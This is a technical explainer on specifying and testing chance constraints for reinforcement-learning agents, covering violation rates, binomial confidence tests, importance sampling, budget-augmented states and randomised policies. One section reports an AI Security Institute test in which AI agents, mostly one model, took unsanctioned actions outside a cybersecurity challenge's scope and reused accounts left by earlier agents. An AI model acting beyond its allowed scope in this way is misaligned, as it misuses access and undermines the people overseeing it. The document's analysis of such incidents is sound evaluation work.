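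Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, describes how aviation derived a target in a similar way. About 10% of serious accidents came from failures of the aeroplane's systems, and new designs should do no worse. This led to a target of at most one serious accident from such failures per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking this total required analysing all the aeroplane's systems together, so regulators assumed, arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the total by a hundred gives each condition a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

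Sources differ on the accident rate behind the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Sofema Aviation's version implies one serious accident per million hours from all causes. Vertical puts the figure at about four per million hours in the 1970s and explains the target as an improvement on that record. The target seems to be based partly on judgement as well as data, but it has lasted. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator planned to apply it to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas.

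The method for choosing the allowed violation rate α is easier to reuse in other applications than a specific value of α. For example, suppose vans with human drivers run out of charge on 20 trips in 10,000, and bad route planning causes a quarter of these cases. A new route planner should then cause no more than 5 such cases in 10,000 trips, so α = 0.0005.

The aviation scale also shows how permissive the usual values of α are. Sofema Aviation lists a failure condition as "probable" if its chance per hour is above about 10⁻⁵, and "extremely improbable" if it is about 10⁻⁹ or less. For one-hour runs, α = 0.001 is a hundred times the threshold for "probable", which may be acceptable if a violation means a late parcel but not if it means a crash.

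Copying the strictest figure would not help, because it is too small to test by running the policy. International standards require a collision risk between aircraft of around 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Campos and Marques (2002), in *On Safety Metrics related to Aircraft Separation*, call this virtually impossible to confirm through simulation and propose related measures that are easier to use. The units also matter, because *FHA*, an air-traffic safety manual, gives the en-route target as 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour *per dimension*, which would allow three times as many across all three. A designer who needs an α this small will have to rely on something besides test runs, such as a physical barrier or a backup controller that engineers can analyse separately.

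### The confidence

The confidence should reflect the cost of accepting a bad policy. Suppose one candidate policy in five has a violation rate above α, and deploying one of these costs £2 million. At δ = 0.95, a bad candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the expected loss per candidate is at most 0.2 × 0.05 × £2 million = £20,000. At δ = 0.99, it is at most £4,000. The higher confidence is worthwhile if the extra testing costs less than about £16,000 per candidate. Without extra testing, a higher δ requires a stricter pass mark, which rejects more good policies.

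With a fixed set of test runs, a tester can claim a smaller α at a lower confidence. For example, 90 runs without a violation support α = 0.05 with 99% confidence, or α = 0.01 with about 60%. Choosing the second claim does not make the policy safer. Raising the confidence δ does not compensate for a large α, because a policy that is certain to meet α = 0.05 can still violate the constraint in about 50,000 of a million runs.

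The two kinds of risk also affect the operator differently. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1% will produce about 1,000 violations in every million runs. A 1% chance of deploying a policy with a 10% violation rate has the same average, but all the violations fall in one deployment out of a hundred, which has about 100,000 of them per million runs. Every run uses the same policy, so a mistaken acceptance affects the whole fleet. α and δ therefore need separate justifications, and multiplying them into a single "safety level" hides this difference.

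### Several constraints

Most agents have more than one limit to respect. If constraint i has an allowed violation rate of αᵢ, then by Boole's inequality

P(at least one violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ.

A designer can therefore fix a total allowance and divide it. The aviation target comes from dividing the total equally into a hundred parts, which lets each engineering team work on its own systems. But a hundred is a guess at the number of such conditions, and if there were 300, the total could reach 3 × 10⁻⁷.

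The allowances need not be equal. Serious harms should have small allowances, and among harms of similar severity, the larger allowance should go to the constraint that reduces reward more when tightened. The sum of the allowances is a loose bound on the combined violation rate when violations coincide. If every run that breaks a speed limit also breaks a distance limit, two allowances of 0.02 give a combined violation rate of at most 0.02, although the bound is 0.04. A single constraint on the event "the run broke any limit", with one α, would avoid this slack, but it would allow the worst harm to take up the whole allowance.

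If a policy must pass a separate test for every constraint, the confidence does not need to be divided among the constraints. A policy that breaks any one of them has at most a 1 − δ chance of passing that constraint's test, and therefore at most a 1 − δ chance of passing every test.

Each extra constraint can reduce the reward a policy earns. When Liu, Luo and colleagues imposed the speed and distance limits together, the learned policies earned much less reward than under either limit alone, though the violation rates hardly changed.

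### A filled-in specification

A hypothetical delivery robot in a hospital makes 100,000 rounds a year. It must not run out of charge or pass close to people at speed. The hospital will tolerate 400 flat batteries and 100 rounds with a close pass each year.

| Choice | Battery | Close passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Trajectory** | One round, from leaving the dock to returning or giving up | Same |
| **Horizon** | Two hours, or 7,200 steps of one second | Same |
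| **Starting conditions** | Full battery; a round drawn at random from last year's delivery log | Same |
| **Trajectory cost C** | Total energy used, in watt-hours | 1 if the robot ever passes within 0.5 m of a person at over 0.5 m/s, otherwise 0 |
| **Discounting** | None | None |
| **Limit d** | 900 | 0 |
| **Source of the limit** | Capacity of 1,000 watt-hours, less a 10% reserve | Hospital safety rule |
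| **Allowed violation rate α** | 400 / 100,000 = 0.004 | 100 / 100,000 = 0.001 |
| **Total allowance** | 0.005 for both constraints together | Same |
| **Confidence δ** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Acceptance rule** | The robot must pass both tests | Same |

Abandoned rounds count as trajectories because the robot could otherwise improve its record by abandoning a round whenever its battery ran low. The specification also needs a requirement on completed deliveries, since a robot that never leaves the dock would satisfy both constraints.

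## Estimating a fixed policy's violation rate from samples

The hospital's specification allows a close pass in at most one round in 1,000 and requires 99% confidence. A tester can support that claim by watching the robot complete 4,603 rounds without a close pass. If one occurs, the test needs about 2,000 more rounds.

These numbers come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of violations in n runs. It applies if every run has the same violation rate p and no run affects another. The policy must therefore stay fixed throughout the test. As Lu and Yi note, samples used to validate one finished policy do not directly certify another, so an engineer who retrains the robot must restart the test. An engineer who tests several candidates and keeps one that passes needs a stricter test.

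### Tests without a violation

A policy with violation rate p completes n runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If its rate exceeds α, this probability is below (1 − α)ⁿ. For confidence δ, the tester needs (1 − α)ⁿ to be at most 1 − δ. Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − α) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − α).

| Allowed violation rate α | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
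|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 29 | 44 |
| **0.05** | 59 | 90 |
| **0.01** | 299 | 459 |
| **0.001** | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the required number of runs n is about 3/α for small α, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − α) ≈ −α. Making α ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more runs.

### Tests with violations

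When k of the n runs break the limit, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the rate u at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability exactly 1 − δ:

Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 1 − δ, summed over j = 0 to k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs are violations. If the true rate were above u, the chance of seeing k or fewer violations would be less than 1 − δ. The policy passes if u is at most α. When k = 0, the sum is just (1 − u)ⁿ, which gives the earlier rule for runs with no violations.

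In the earlier case of 8 violations in 200 runs, the observed rate is 4%, but the 95% upper bound is 7.1%, so the test does not show that the violation rate is at most α = 0.05. One violation in 59 runs gives an upper bound of 7.8%. At α = 0.05, a test that allows one violation needs 93 runs, and a test that allows two needs 124.

The tester has to choose between these tests before starting. Someone who plans 59 runs and extends the test to 93 after seeing one violation gives a policy two chances to pass. A policy with a violation rate just over 5% will then pass about 7.5% of the time, so the real confidence is 92.5%.

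Simpler formulas can also overstate the confidence. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) gives one for samples of more than 50 runs that replaces the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. At α = 0.05, a policy passes after 52 runs without a violation, which provide only 93% confidence. The exact bound is easy to compute, so there is little reason to approximate it.

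### Good policies that fail the test

The 59-run test rejects most policies that break the limit too often, but it also rejects many that comply. A policy with a true violation rate of 2%, below the allowed 5%, completes 59 runs without a violation only 30% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a true rate below 0.09%.

The probability that a good policy passes is the power of the test. A larger test that tolerates some violations has more power at the same confidence:

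| Runs | Violations tolerated | Pass rate if the true rate is 2% | Pass rate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **59** | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| **93** | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| **124** | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| **311** | 9 | 90% | over 99% |

In all four tests, a policy whose violation rate exceeds the 5% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The extra runs therefore reduce the developer's risk of rejecting a good policy. They also protect the public indirectly, because a developer whose good policies keep failing will be tempted to repeat the test until one passes.

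The hospital's zero-violation test is similarly harsh. A robot that makes a close pass in one of every 10,000 rounds on average has a tenth of the violation rate the specification allows, but it still has a 37% chance of failing the test by making at least one close pass in 4,603 rounds.

### Hoeffding's bound

Many papers on reinforcement learning use Hoeffding's inequality instead. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that the observed average falls below the true average by t or more to at most exp(−2nt²). The resulting upper bound on the violation rate is

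observed rate + √( ln(1/(1 − δ)) / 2n ).

For 8 violations in 200 runs, Hoeffding's upper bound on the violation rate at 95% confidence is 12.7%, compared with 7.1% from the exact calculation. The difference grows as α shrinks. Even with no violations, Hoeffding's bound requires 600 runs for α = 0.05, 14,979 for α = 0.01 and about 1.5 million for α = 0.001, which is 500 times what the exact rule requires.

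Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it uses only the range of the outcomes. It must also hold for outcomes that are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which vary far more than violations that happen once in a thousand runs. The sample size it requires grows as 1/α², while the exact sample size grows as 1/α. The inequality is useful for bounding an average cost, because it works for any quantity with a known range, but it is unnecessary for a count of violations, whose exact distribution is known.

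### Finding a limit from the data

Sometimes the acceptable violation rate is known and the limit d has to be found. For example, an operator with a trained delivery robot may want to know how much energy to reserve so that 95% of rounds will finish. That amount is the 95% quantile of the cost, the smallest value that at least 95% of rounds do not exceed.

With 59 runs, the operator can be 95% confident that the largest observed cost is at least as high as this quantile. As in the calculation for clean runs, the probability that all 59 costs fall below the quantile is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 93 runs, the operator can use the second-largest cost, and with 124 the third-largest.

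Statisticians call such a value a tolerance limit. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Wilks found the first satisfactory solution, and Robbins later proved that a limit valid for every distribution has to come from the ordered sample values. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) write in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* that the German nuclear safety institute, GRS, brought the method into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

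The limit can vary widely from one sample to the next. Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from a skewed (lognormal) distribution whose 95% quantile is about 27.7. The largest value exceeded the quantile in about 940 of the samples, close to the expected 952. But the largest values ranged from 22 to 132, so an unlucky operator would reserve nearly five times as much energy as necessary. Pál and Makai object that an analyst who repeats the procedure has an even chance of getting a higher limit the second time. This objection concerns precision, since Wilks's method guarantees only that the limit will be high enough in 95% of samples. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) notes that setting the limit at a lower-ranked value, such as the second-largest, reduces the variation but requires more runs.

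*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) emphasises another drawback, which is that the limit must be an observed value. With 100 runs, the second-largest cost bounds the 95% quantile with 96% confidence and the third-largest with 88%. An operator who wants 95% confidence has to use the second-largest, which is slightly higher than necessary.

With fewer than 59 runs, no observed value will do, and the operator has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. Blatman and colleagues compare several assumptions for radiological surveys, which may have only about ten measurements. Applying their formulas to Pál and Makai's distribution, with its exact mean and standard deviation, gives these limits:

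| Assumption about the costs | Limit | Share of runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal distribution** | 25.9 | 6.6% |
| **Convex tail** | 33.4 | 2.2% |
| **Single peak** | 35.2 | 1.7% |
| **Finite mean and variance only** | 45.9 | 0.4% |

The normal curve gives a limit that is too low, because the true distribution has a longer right tail. The weaker assumptions give a safe but more conservative limit here. In practice, the operator also has to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and estimates from a small sample can be too low. Blatman and colleagues therefore recompute the limit on thousands of random resamples of the data and take a high value from the results.

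Whether it is safer for the limit to be too high or too low depends on its use. An operator reserving energy wants a limit that is unlikely to be too low. But if the limit comes from records of human drivers and the new controller must do at least as well as them, a worse controller could pass if the limit is too high. With 59 recorded trips, the seventh-largest cost is at or below the drivers' 95% quantile with 97% confidence, so it is the safer choice for d in the second case.

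When the limit is known in advance, Pál and Makai recommend the binomial test described above, which counts the runs that exceed the limit. The test also works with several limits at once, because a run counts as a violation if it exceeds any of them.

### AISI's agent runs of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks and found 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Mythos 5.

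If the trajectory cost C is the number of unsanctioned actions in a run, the average cost is 19/122, or 0.16 actions per run. With d = 0, 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%) violate the constraint, and the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 13.5%. The average cost is nearly twice the observed violation rate because the runs with violations contained about two unsanctioned actions each.

| | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share | 95% upper bound | Actions per run |
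|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All models** | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 0.16 |
| **Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 33.7% | 0.40 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.06 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% | 0 |

The binomial calculation assumes the 122 runs were independent draws with one violation rate, but they were not. A violation in one Mythos 5 run is a reason to expect more violations in other Mythos 5 runs, but it is little evidence about the other models. The pooled share of 8.2% describes a mixture of models that nobody will deploy, and it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The upper bound of 13.5% is lower than the share observed for Mythos 5. The last row also pools five models with about nine runs each, and nine runs of one model without a violation would give an upper bound of 28%.

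Pooling the tasks causes the same problem. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, so these runs probably shared a higher risk of violation.

Separating the models and tasks would not make the runs independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. It also stopped all the runs once it found out about the incident, so the results partly determined when the test ended.

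Dependence between runs can widen the uncertainty considerably. In an extreme case, if runs came in batches of ten and every run in a batch had the same outcome, the 122 runs would amount to about 12 independent observations, and one bad batch out of 12 has an upper bound of 34%. AISI's counts show that the behaviour occurred, mostly in one model, but the bounds in the table are only rough guides to how often it would recur even under the same conditions. Those conditions included open internet access and disabled safeguards, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate the likelihood under other conditions.

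### Violations too rare to count

For very small violation rates, the number of test runs needed becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates this number for self-driving cars, treating each mile as a run. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

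The calculation also assumes the rate is the same for every mile. A company that updates its software during the 12.5 years is no longer testing one fixed policy.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous situations more common in the test and weighting violations to correct for this. If a situation has probability P in deployment and Q in the test, each violation in that situation counts as P/Q of a violation. Dividing the sum of these weights by the number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the violation rate.

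For example, a car meets ice on one trip in 1,000 and crashes on one icy trip in ten, but never on a dry road. Its true violation rate is 0.0001. A tester who makes half the simulated trips icy gives each icy crash a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 trips there will be about 50 crashes, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 14% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need over 500,000 trips for the same precision.

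The tester has to know how common ice is in deployment and account for every other situation in which the car can crash. If the car also crashes on one dry trip in 10,000, the true rate is 0.0002. About 500 of the test trips are dry, so there is a 95% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the estimate stays near 0.0001. In the other 5% of tests, at least one dry trip ends in a crash with a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to 0.002 or more. The method is still unbiased, but a single test can be badly wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound also does not apply to weighted counts.

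### Searching for failures

Often nobody knows which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed learning them from weaker versions of the agent:

1. Collect failures from earlier stages of training, when the agent failed more often.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation.
3. Test the finished agent mainly in situations where the network predicts failure.
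4. Weight the results as in importance sampling to estimate the violation rate.

Some of these situations will lead to failure only part of the time. The estimate then varies least if the tester samples each situation in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its failure probability. If two situations are equally likely to occur naturally but one fails 100 times as often, the tester should therefore sample that one only ten times as often.

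On simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, the method found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than ordinary sampling, taking minutes to hours instead of days. This speedup depends on the finished agent failing in the same kinds of situations as its earlier versions. If training replaced the old failures with new ones, the method will search the wrong situations.

A search without weights can prove that a failure exists, but it cannot give a violation rate. Ten crashes in 100 hand-picked situations do not mean that 10% of trips end in a crash, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

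Later work extended the idea from starting situations to events during a run. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and weighted the results to keep the estimates unbiased. They tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks among simulated cars and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Computing the weights requires a model of how often human drivers make each manoeuvre, so errors in that model also affect the estimated crash rate.

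Prashant and Easwaran use a search to improve the agent as well. They sample trajectories and compute two boundaries around the safe states, one stricter than the other. A generative neural network then produces states between the two boundaries, where the agent's safety is uncertain, and the agent trains on these states. In their experiments, this narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the violation rate much more effectively than adding random disturbances. But training changes the policy, so the tester needs new trajectories to estimate the new policy's violation rate.

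### Using runs from another policy

An operator may want to use thousands of recorded runs from an older policy to estimate a new policy's violation rate before letting it act. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for the whole distribution of returns, the total rewards of the runs. The same method works for costs. At each step of a recorded run, it divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old policy's, and it multiplies these ratios over all the steps to get the run's weight. The weighted share of runs with a cost above d estimates the new policy's violation rate.

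Repeating this for many values of d gives the entire cost distribution. Chandak and colleagues put confidence bounds around the distribution and use them to bound the average, the quantiles and the CVaR from the same data. The new policy doesn't have to be run, which is valuable when a violation during testing would hurt someone. The method requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, that the log includes the action probabilities or allows a good estimate of them, and that the environment has not changed.

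The weights vary more widely as runs get longer, so the recorded runs provide less information about the new policy. Suppose each run offers ten chances to take a shortcut, which the old policy took 20% of the time and the new one takes 60% of the time. Each shortcut taken multiplies the run's weight by 3, and each one not taken halves it, so weights range from 0.001 to 59,049. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100,000 recorded runs are equivalent to about 98 runs of the new policy. With 20 choices per run, they would be equivalent to less than one.

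The log can also miss a whole type of failure. The new policy will take all ten shortcuts in 0.6% of its runs, but the old policy did so only about once in ten million. If such runs always break the limit, a log of 100,000 runs will almost certainly contain none of them, even though they alone give the new policy a violation rate of 0.6%, six times the hospital's allowance for close passes.

Lu and Yi avoid multiplying ratios over a whole run by sampling single steps. They draw the same number of next states for every state–action pair and work out which transition probabilities are consistent with the data. They then calculate backwards from the end of the run, always using the consistent probabilities that make a violation most likely. If the true probabilities are among the consistent ones, the result is an upper bound on the policy's violation rate. The same samples work for every policy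 in the class they consider, including one chosen after seeing the data. The method needs a finite number of states and a simulator that can start from any of them. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs, so the method suits small planning problems better than robots that steer by camera.

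## What the policy must remember, and when it must randomise

An agent that only maximises reward in a Markov decision process does not need to remember the past to act optimally. A limit on the cost of a whole trajectory changes this, because the cost already incurred determines how much more the agent can incur without exceeding the limit.

Suppose a run has two stages, and its total cost may exceed the limit d = 10 with probability at most α = 0.1. The first stage costs 2 or 9 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second stage, the agent chooses between a slow action, with a cost of 1 and no reward, and a fast action, with a cost of 5 and a reward of 1. After a first-stage cost of 2, both actions stay within the limit. After a cost of 9, the slow action brings the total to exactly 10, but the fast action brings it to 14.

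A policy that doesn't depend on the first-stage cost must go fast with the same probability p in both cases. It breaks the limit in a fraction 0.5p of runs, so p can be at most 0.2, and its expected reward is also at most 0.2. A policy that depends on the remaining budget can go fast always after a cost of 2 and 20% of the time after a cost of 9. Its violation rate is also 0.1, but its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

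| | Best reward without randomising | Best reward with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind to past cost** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Sees the remaining budget** | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Most of the gain comes from memory. An agent that goes fast only after a cost of 2 never breaks the limit and earns 0.5. Randomising adds 0.1.

If the limit of 10 applied to the average cost instead, memory would not help here. The average cost is 6.5 + 4p, where p is now the overall share of runs in which the agent goes fast. With or without memory, the agent can go fast in up to 87.5% of runs, and it makes no difference which ones.

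### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The remedy is to add the remaining budget b to the state. The budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent also needs to know the time step t, because a budget of 3 may be enough for two more steps but not for two hundred.

Let qₜ(s, b) be the probability that the run ends over its limit, given state s and remaining budget b at time t. If the policy chooses action a there, then

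qₜ(s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) qₜ₊₁(s′, b − c(s, a)), summed over the next states s′.

At the end of the run, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. Lu and Yi prove a recursion of this kind for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation. For a random policy, the right-hand side is averaged over its actions. In the example, the second stage starts with a remaining budget of 8 or 1. The violation probability is 0 with a budget of 8 and 0.2 with a budget of 1, so it is 0.1 at the start of the run.

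If the designer picks the action with the smallest q at every step, the same calculation gives the lowest violation rate any policy can achieve, which shows whether α is attainable. This requires known transition probabilities, but Lu and Yi also have a version for unknown ones.

Tracking the remaining budget makes the state space much larger. A table of q needs a finite number of budget levels, so Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and the cost of each step up. This rounding never understates the violation rate, but it can greatly overstate it. The hospital robot has 900 watt-hours for 7,200 one-second steps. If the table counts whole watt-hours, every second that uses any energy counts as a full watt-hour, and the budget is gone in 15 minutes. Counting in thousandths of a watt-hour keeps the total rounding error below 7.2 watt-hours, but it takes 900,000 budget levels at each of 7,200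 steps, or about 6.5 billion entries for every state of the original problem. For the limit on close passes, the robot only has to remember whether one has already happened, so adding this limit to the energy limit only doubles the table.

Exact planning can be hard even in small problems. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that finding even one deterministic policy that meets a chance constraint is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently. The number of possible budgets helps explain why, since twenty steps with two possible costs each can produce over a million different totals.

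That work gives efficient approximations for expected-cost and almost-sure constraints, but excludes chance constraints as provably impossible to approximate. Whether they are impossible depends on the definition of approximation. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an algorithm that also covers chance constraints and loses no reward, but may overshoot the constraint by a small margin. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows the same kind of overshoot for a running total that must stay within its limit at every moment with probability one. A designer who cannot accept the overshoot can first tighten the constraint by the margin, which sacrifices some reward.

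### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the remaining budget to train agents for the strictest case, α = 0. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) They change the environment and leave the learning algorithm alone:

1. Add the remaining budget to what the agent observes, divided by d so that it starts at 1.
2. Subtract each step's safety cost from it.
3. While the budget is not negative, charge the agent the ordinary cost of the task, such as its distance from the goal.
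4. Once the budget is negative, charge a fixed penalty n at every step instead.

With an infinite penalty, any policy that has a positive probability of breaking the limit has an infinite expected cost, so an optimal policy with a finite expected cost also solves the almost-sure problem. In practice, the penalty n must be finite, which can make a small risk worth taking. For example, if going over budget brings a total penalty of 500, an action that saves 1 unit of task cost but adds a 0.1% risk of going over still lowers the expected cost, because the risk adds only 0.5. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. In their double-pendulum experiment, however, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme safety costs, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems in training.

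Sootla and colleagues applied the method to three standard algorithms on a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum. All the test trajectories stayed within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded it on some. They tested on 100 trajectories. For a single policy, 100 runs without a violation support a violation rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence, which is weaker than their description of the policies as safe with probability one. On the harder Safety Gym navigation tasks, a few of the method's trajectories broke the limit.

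They also removed the budget from the agent's observations but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent then left much of its budget unused and did much worse at the task, like the blind policy in the two-stage example. The change did little harm on the single pendulum. Every test run there began near the same position, so the remaining budget at a given time was similar across runs and the agent had little to remember. An engineer who tested only on such a task could wrongly conclude that the budget variable is unnecessary.

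Because the limit is now the starting value of a variable, one policy can serve several limits. Agents trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to limits of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only at 60, which had a few violations. However, each constraint adds a dimension to the state, which can slow learning, and the agent can still break the limit during training. The agent's behaviour after the budget runs out is a separate problem.

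### Why two acceptable policies may not mix

Consider another two-stage run with a limit of 10, where each stage offers an action that costs 1 and one that costs 9. The policy knows which stage it is in but not what it has spent. It chooses the expensive action with probability p₁ in the first stage and p₂ in the second. Only two expensive actions break the limit, so

violation rate = p₁p₂, and average cost = 2 + 8p₁ + 8p₂.

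With α = 0.1, the policies (p₁, p₂) = (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are both acceptable. Their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), has the same average cost of 10.8 but a violation rate of 30%. The set of acceptable policies is therefore not convex, and an algorithm that moves in a straight line from one acceptable policy to another may pass through unacceptable ones.

In longer problems, the average cost is not a linear function of the action probabilities either, because early actions affect which states the agent reaches. A change of variables makes expected-cost problems linear. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The average cost is the sum of x(s, a)c(s, a), and the expected reward has the same form. The only other conditions are that x(s, a) is never negative and that the expected visits to each state equal the expected arrivals there. A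 linear program can therefore find the best x, and the policy takes each action in a state with probability proportional to x(s, a).

These numbers don't determine the violation rate. In the first example, suppose one agent goes fast at random half the time and another goes fast only after a cost of 2. Both agents take each second-stage action equally often, but the first breaks the limit in 25% of runs and the second never does.

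Adding the remaining budget and time to the state restores the linear structure. Assigning a cost of 1 to each run that ends over budget then turns the problem into an expected-cost problem with many more states. If the transition probabilities are known and the table is small enough, a linear program finds the best policy. With one limit on the violation rate, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one of the enlarged states. In the first example, this is the state with a remaining budget of 1.

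### Tossing a coin between two actions

*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that depend only on the current state. It requires that, from any safe state, the agent stays safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. For runs longer than T steps, this is weaker than applying the same limit to the whole run, because risk accumulates from one stretch of T steps to the next.

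Their main theorem states that some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state, using a weighted coin. Let Q(a) be the expected reward from taking action a now and then following the optimal policy, and let P(a) be the probability of staying safe for T steps. The policy picks actions a₁ and a₂ and a weight w to maximise

wQ(a₁) + (1 − w)Q(a₂), subject to wP(a₁) + (1 − w)P(a₂) ≥ 1 − α.

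Two actions are enough, as can be seen by plotting each action as a point with its risk on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Randomising among actions can reach any point in the region they enclose. The highest reward at a given risk lies on the upper edge of that region, where every point is either an action or on a line between two of them.

The theorem assumes that the set of actions is closed and bounded, that rewards and dynamics are continuous, and that a trajectory has zero probability of just touching the edge of the safe set. When α = 0, a deterministic policy is enough, because no safer action can compensate for a risky one. When α is positive, randomising helps if the best deterministic reward is a strictly convex function of α around the chosen value, meaning that each equal increase in allowed risk adds more reward than the last.

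Shen and colleagues train an approximate version:

1. Choose a range of allowed violation rates or cost limits.
2. Train a separate policy for each with an existing algorithm.
3. Use a linear program to find the weights on these policies that give the highest average reward while keeping the average risk within α. At most two policies need a positive weight.
4. At each step of a run, toss a coin with those weights and take the action of the chosen policy.

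The linear program predicts the violation rate correctly if a coin tossed once per run chooses between the two policies, because the rate is then the weighted average of theirs. Tossing at every step produces a different policy. With equal weights on (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) from the earlier example, the linear program predicts a violation rate of 10%, but tossing at each stage gives 30%. An engineer who uses this method should toss once per run or measure the violation rate of the combined policy. Shen and colleagues acknowledge a different gap. Their weights are the same in every state, while the theorem allows them to vary.

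They first tested the idea on a point that moves with random disturbances towards a goal past two circular danger zones. At a violation rate of 17%, the mean reward was 0.8667 for the deterministic policy, which took a detour, and 1.8259 for the coin-tossing policy. The coin-tossing policy did better because it sometimes took the direct route between the zones and made a wider detour the rest of the time. Above about 22%, the deterministic policy could also take the direct route, and the advantage disappeared.

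The evidence from Safety Gym is weaker. Shen and colleagues combined policies from four algorithms on two navigation tasks, PointGoal2 and CarGoal2. Their results, reported only as plots, show higher mean rewards at the same average cost where the reward curve was convex, and no gain elsewhere. These runs limited expected cost, not the violation rate. They also measured, over only 25 trajectories, how often collisions occurred within 3, 10 and 30 consecutive steps, and found that this rose with average cost. That trend does not show that two policies with equal average costs have equal violation rates.

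### Defending a deliberate risk

McMahan argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and easier to trust than random ones, and gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. The problem is more serious in the two-stage example, where after a cost of 9 the policy still goes fast one time in five, even though this is certain to break the limit. If someone is harmed, the operator will have to explain that a safe action was available and the policy rejected it at random.

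Tossing the coin once, before each run, would stop the car from switching between plans on the road. Logging the result would let investigators reproduce the run, though neither measure would give the injured person a better reason for the choice.

Another option is to remove the randomness after training. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses this for expected-cost constraints, assuming that rewards and costs vary smoothly. This seems reasonable for small exploratory noise around one action, but not for a random choice between two very different actions. In the two-stage example with α = 0.3, the best policy goes fast 60% of the time after a cost of 9. If it always took the more likely action, it would go fast every time after that cost, and the violation rate would be 50%.

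A designer can instead look for the best deterministic policy from the start and measure how much reward is lost. In the original example the loss is 0.1 out of 0.6, which many operators would gladly accept to avoid every violation.

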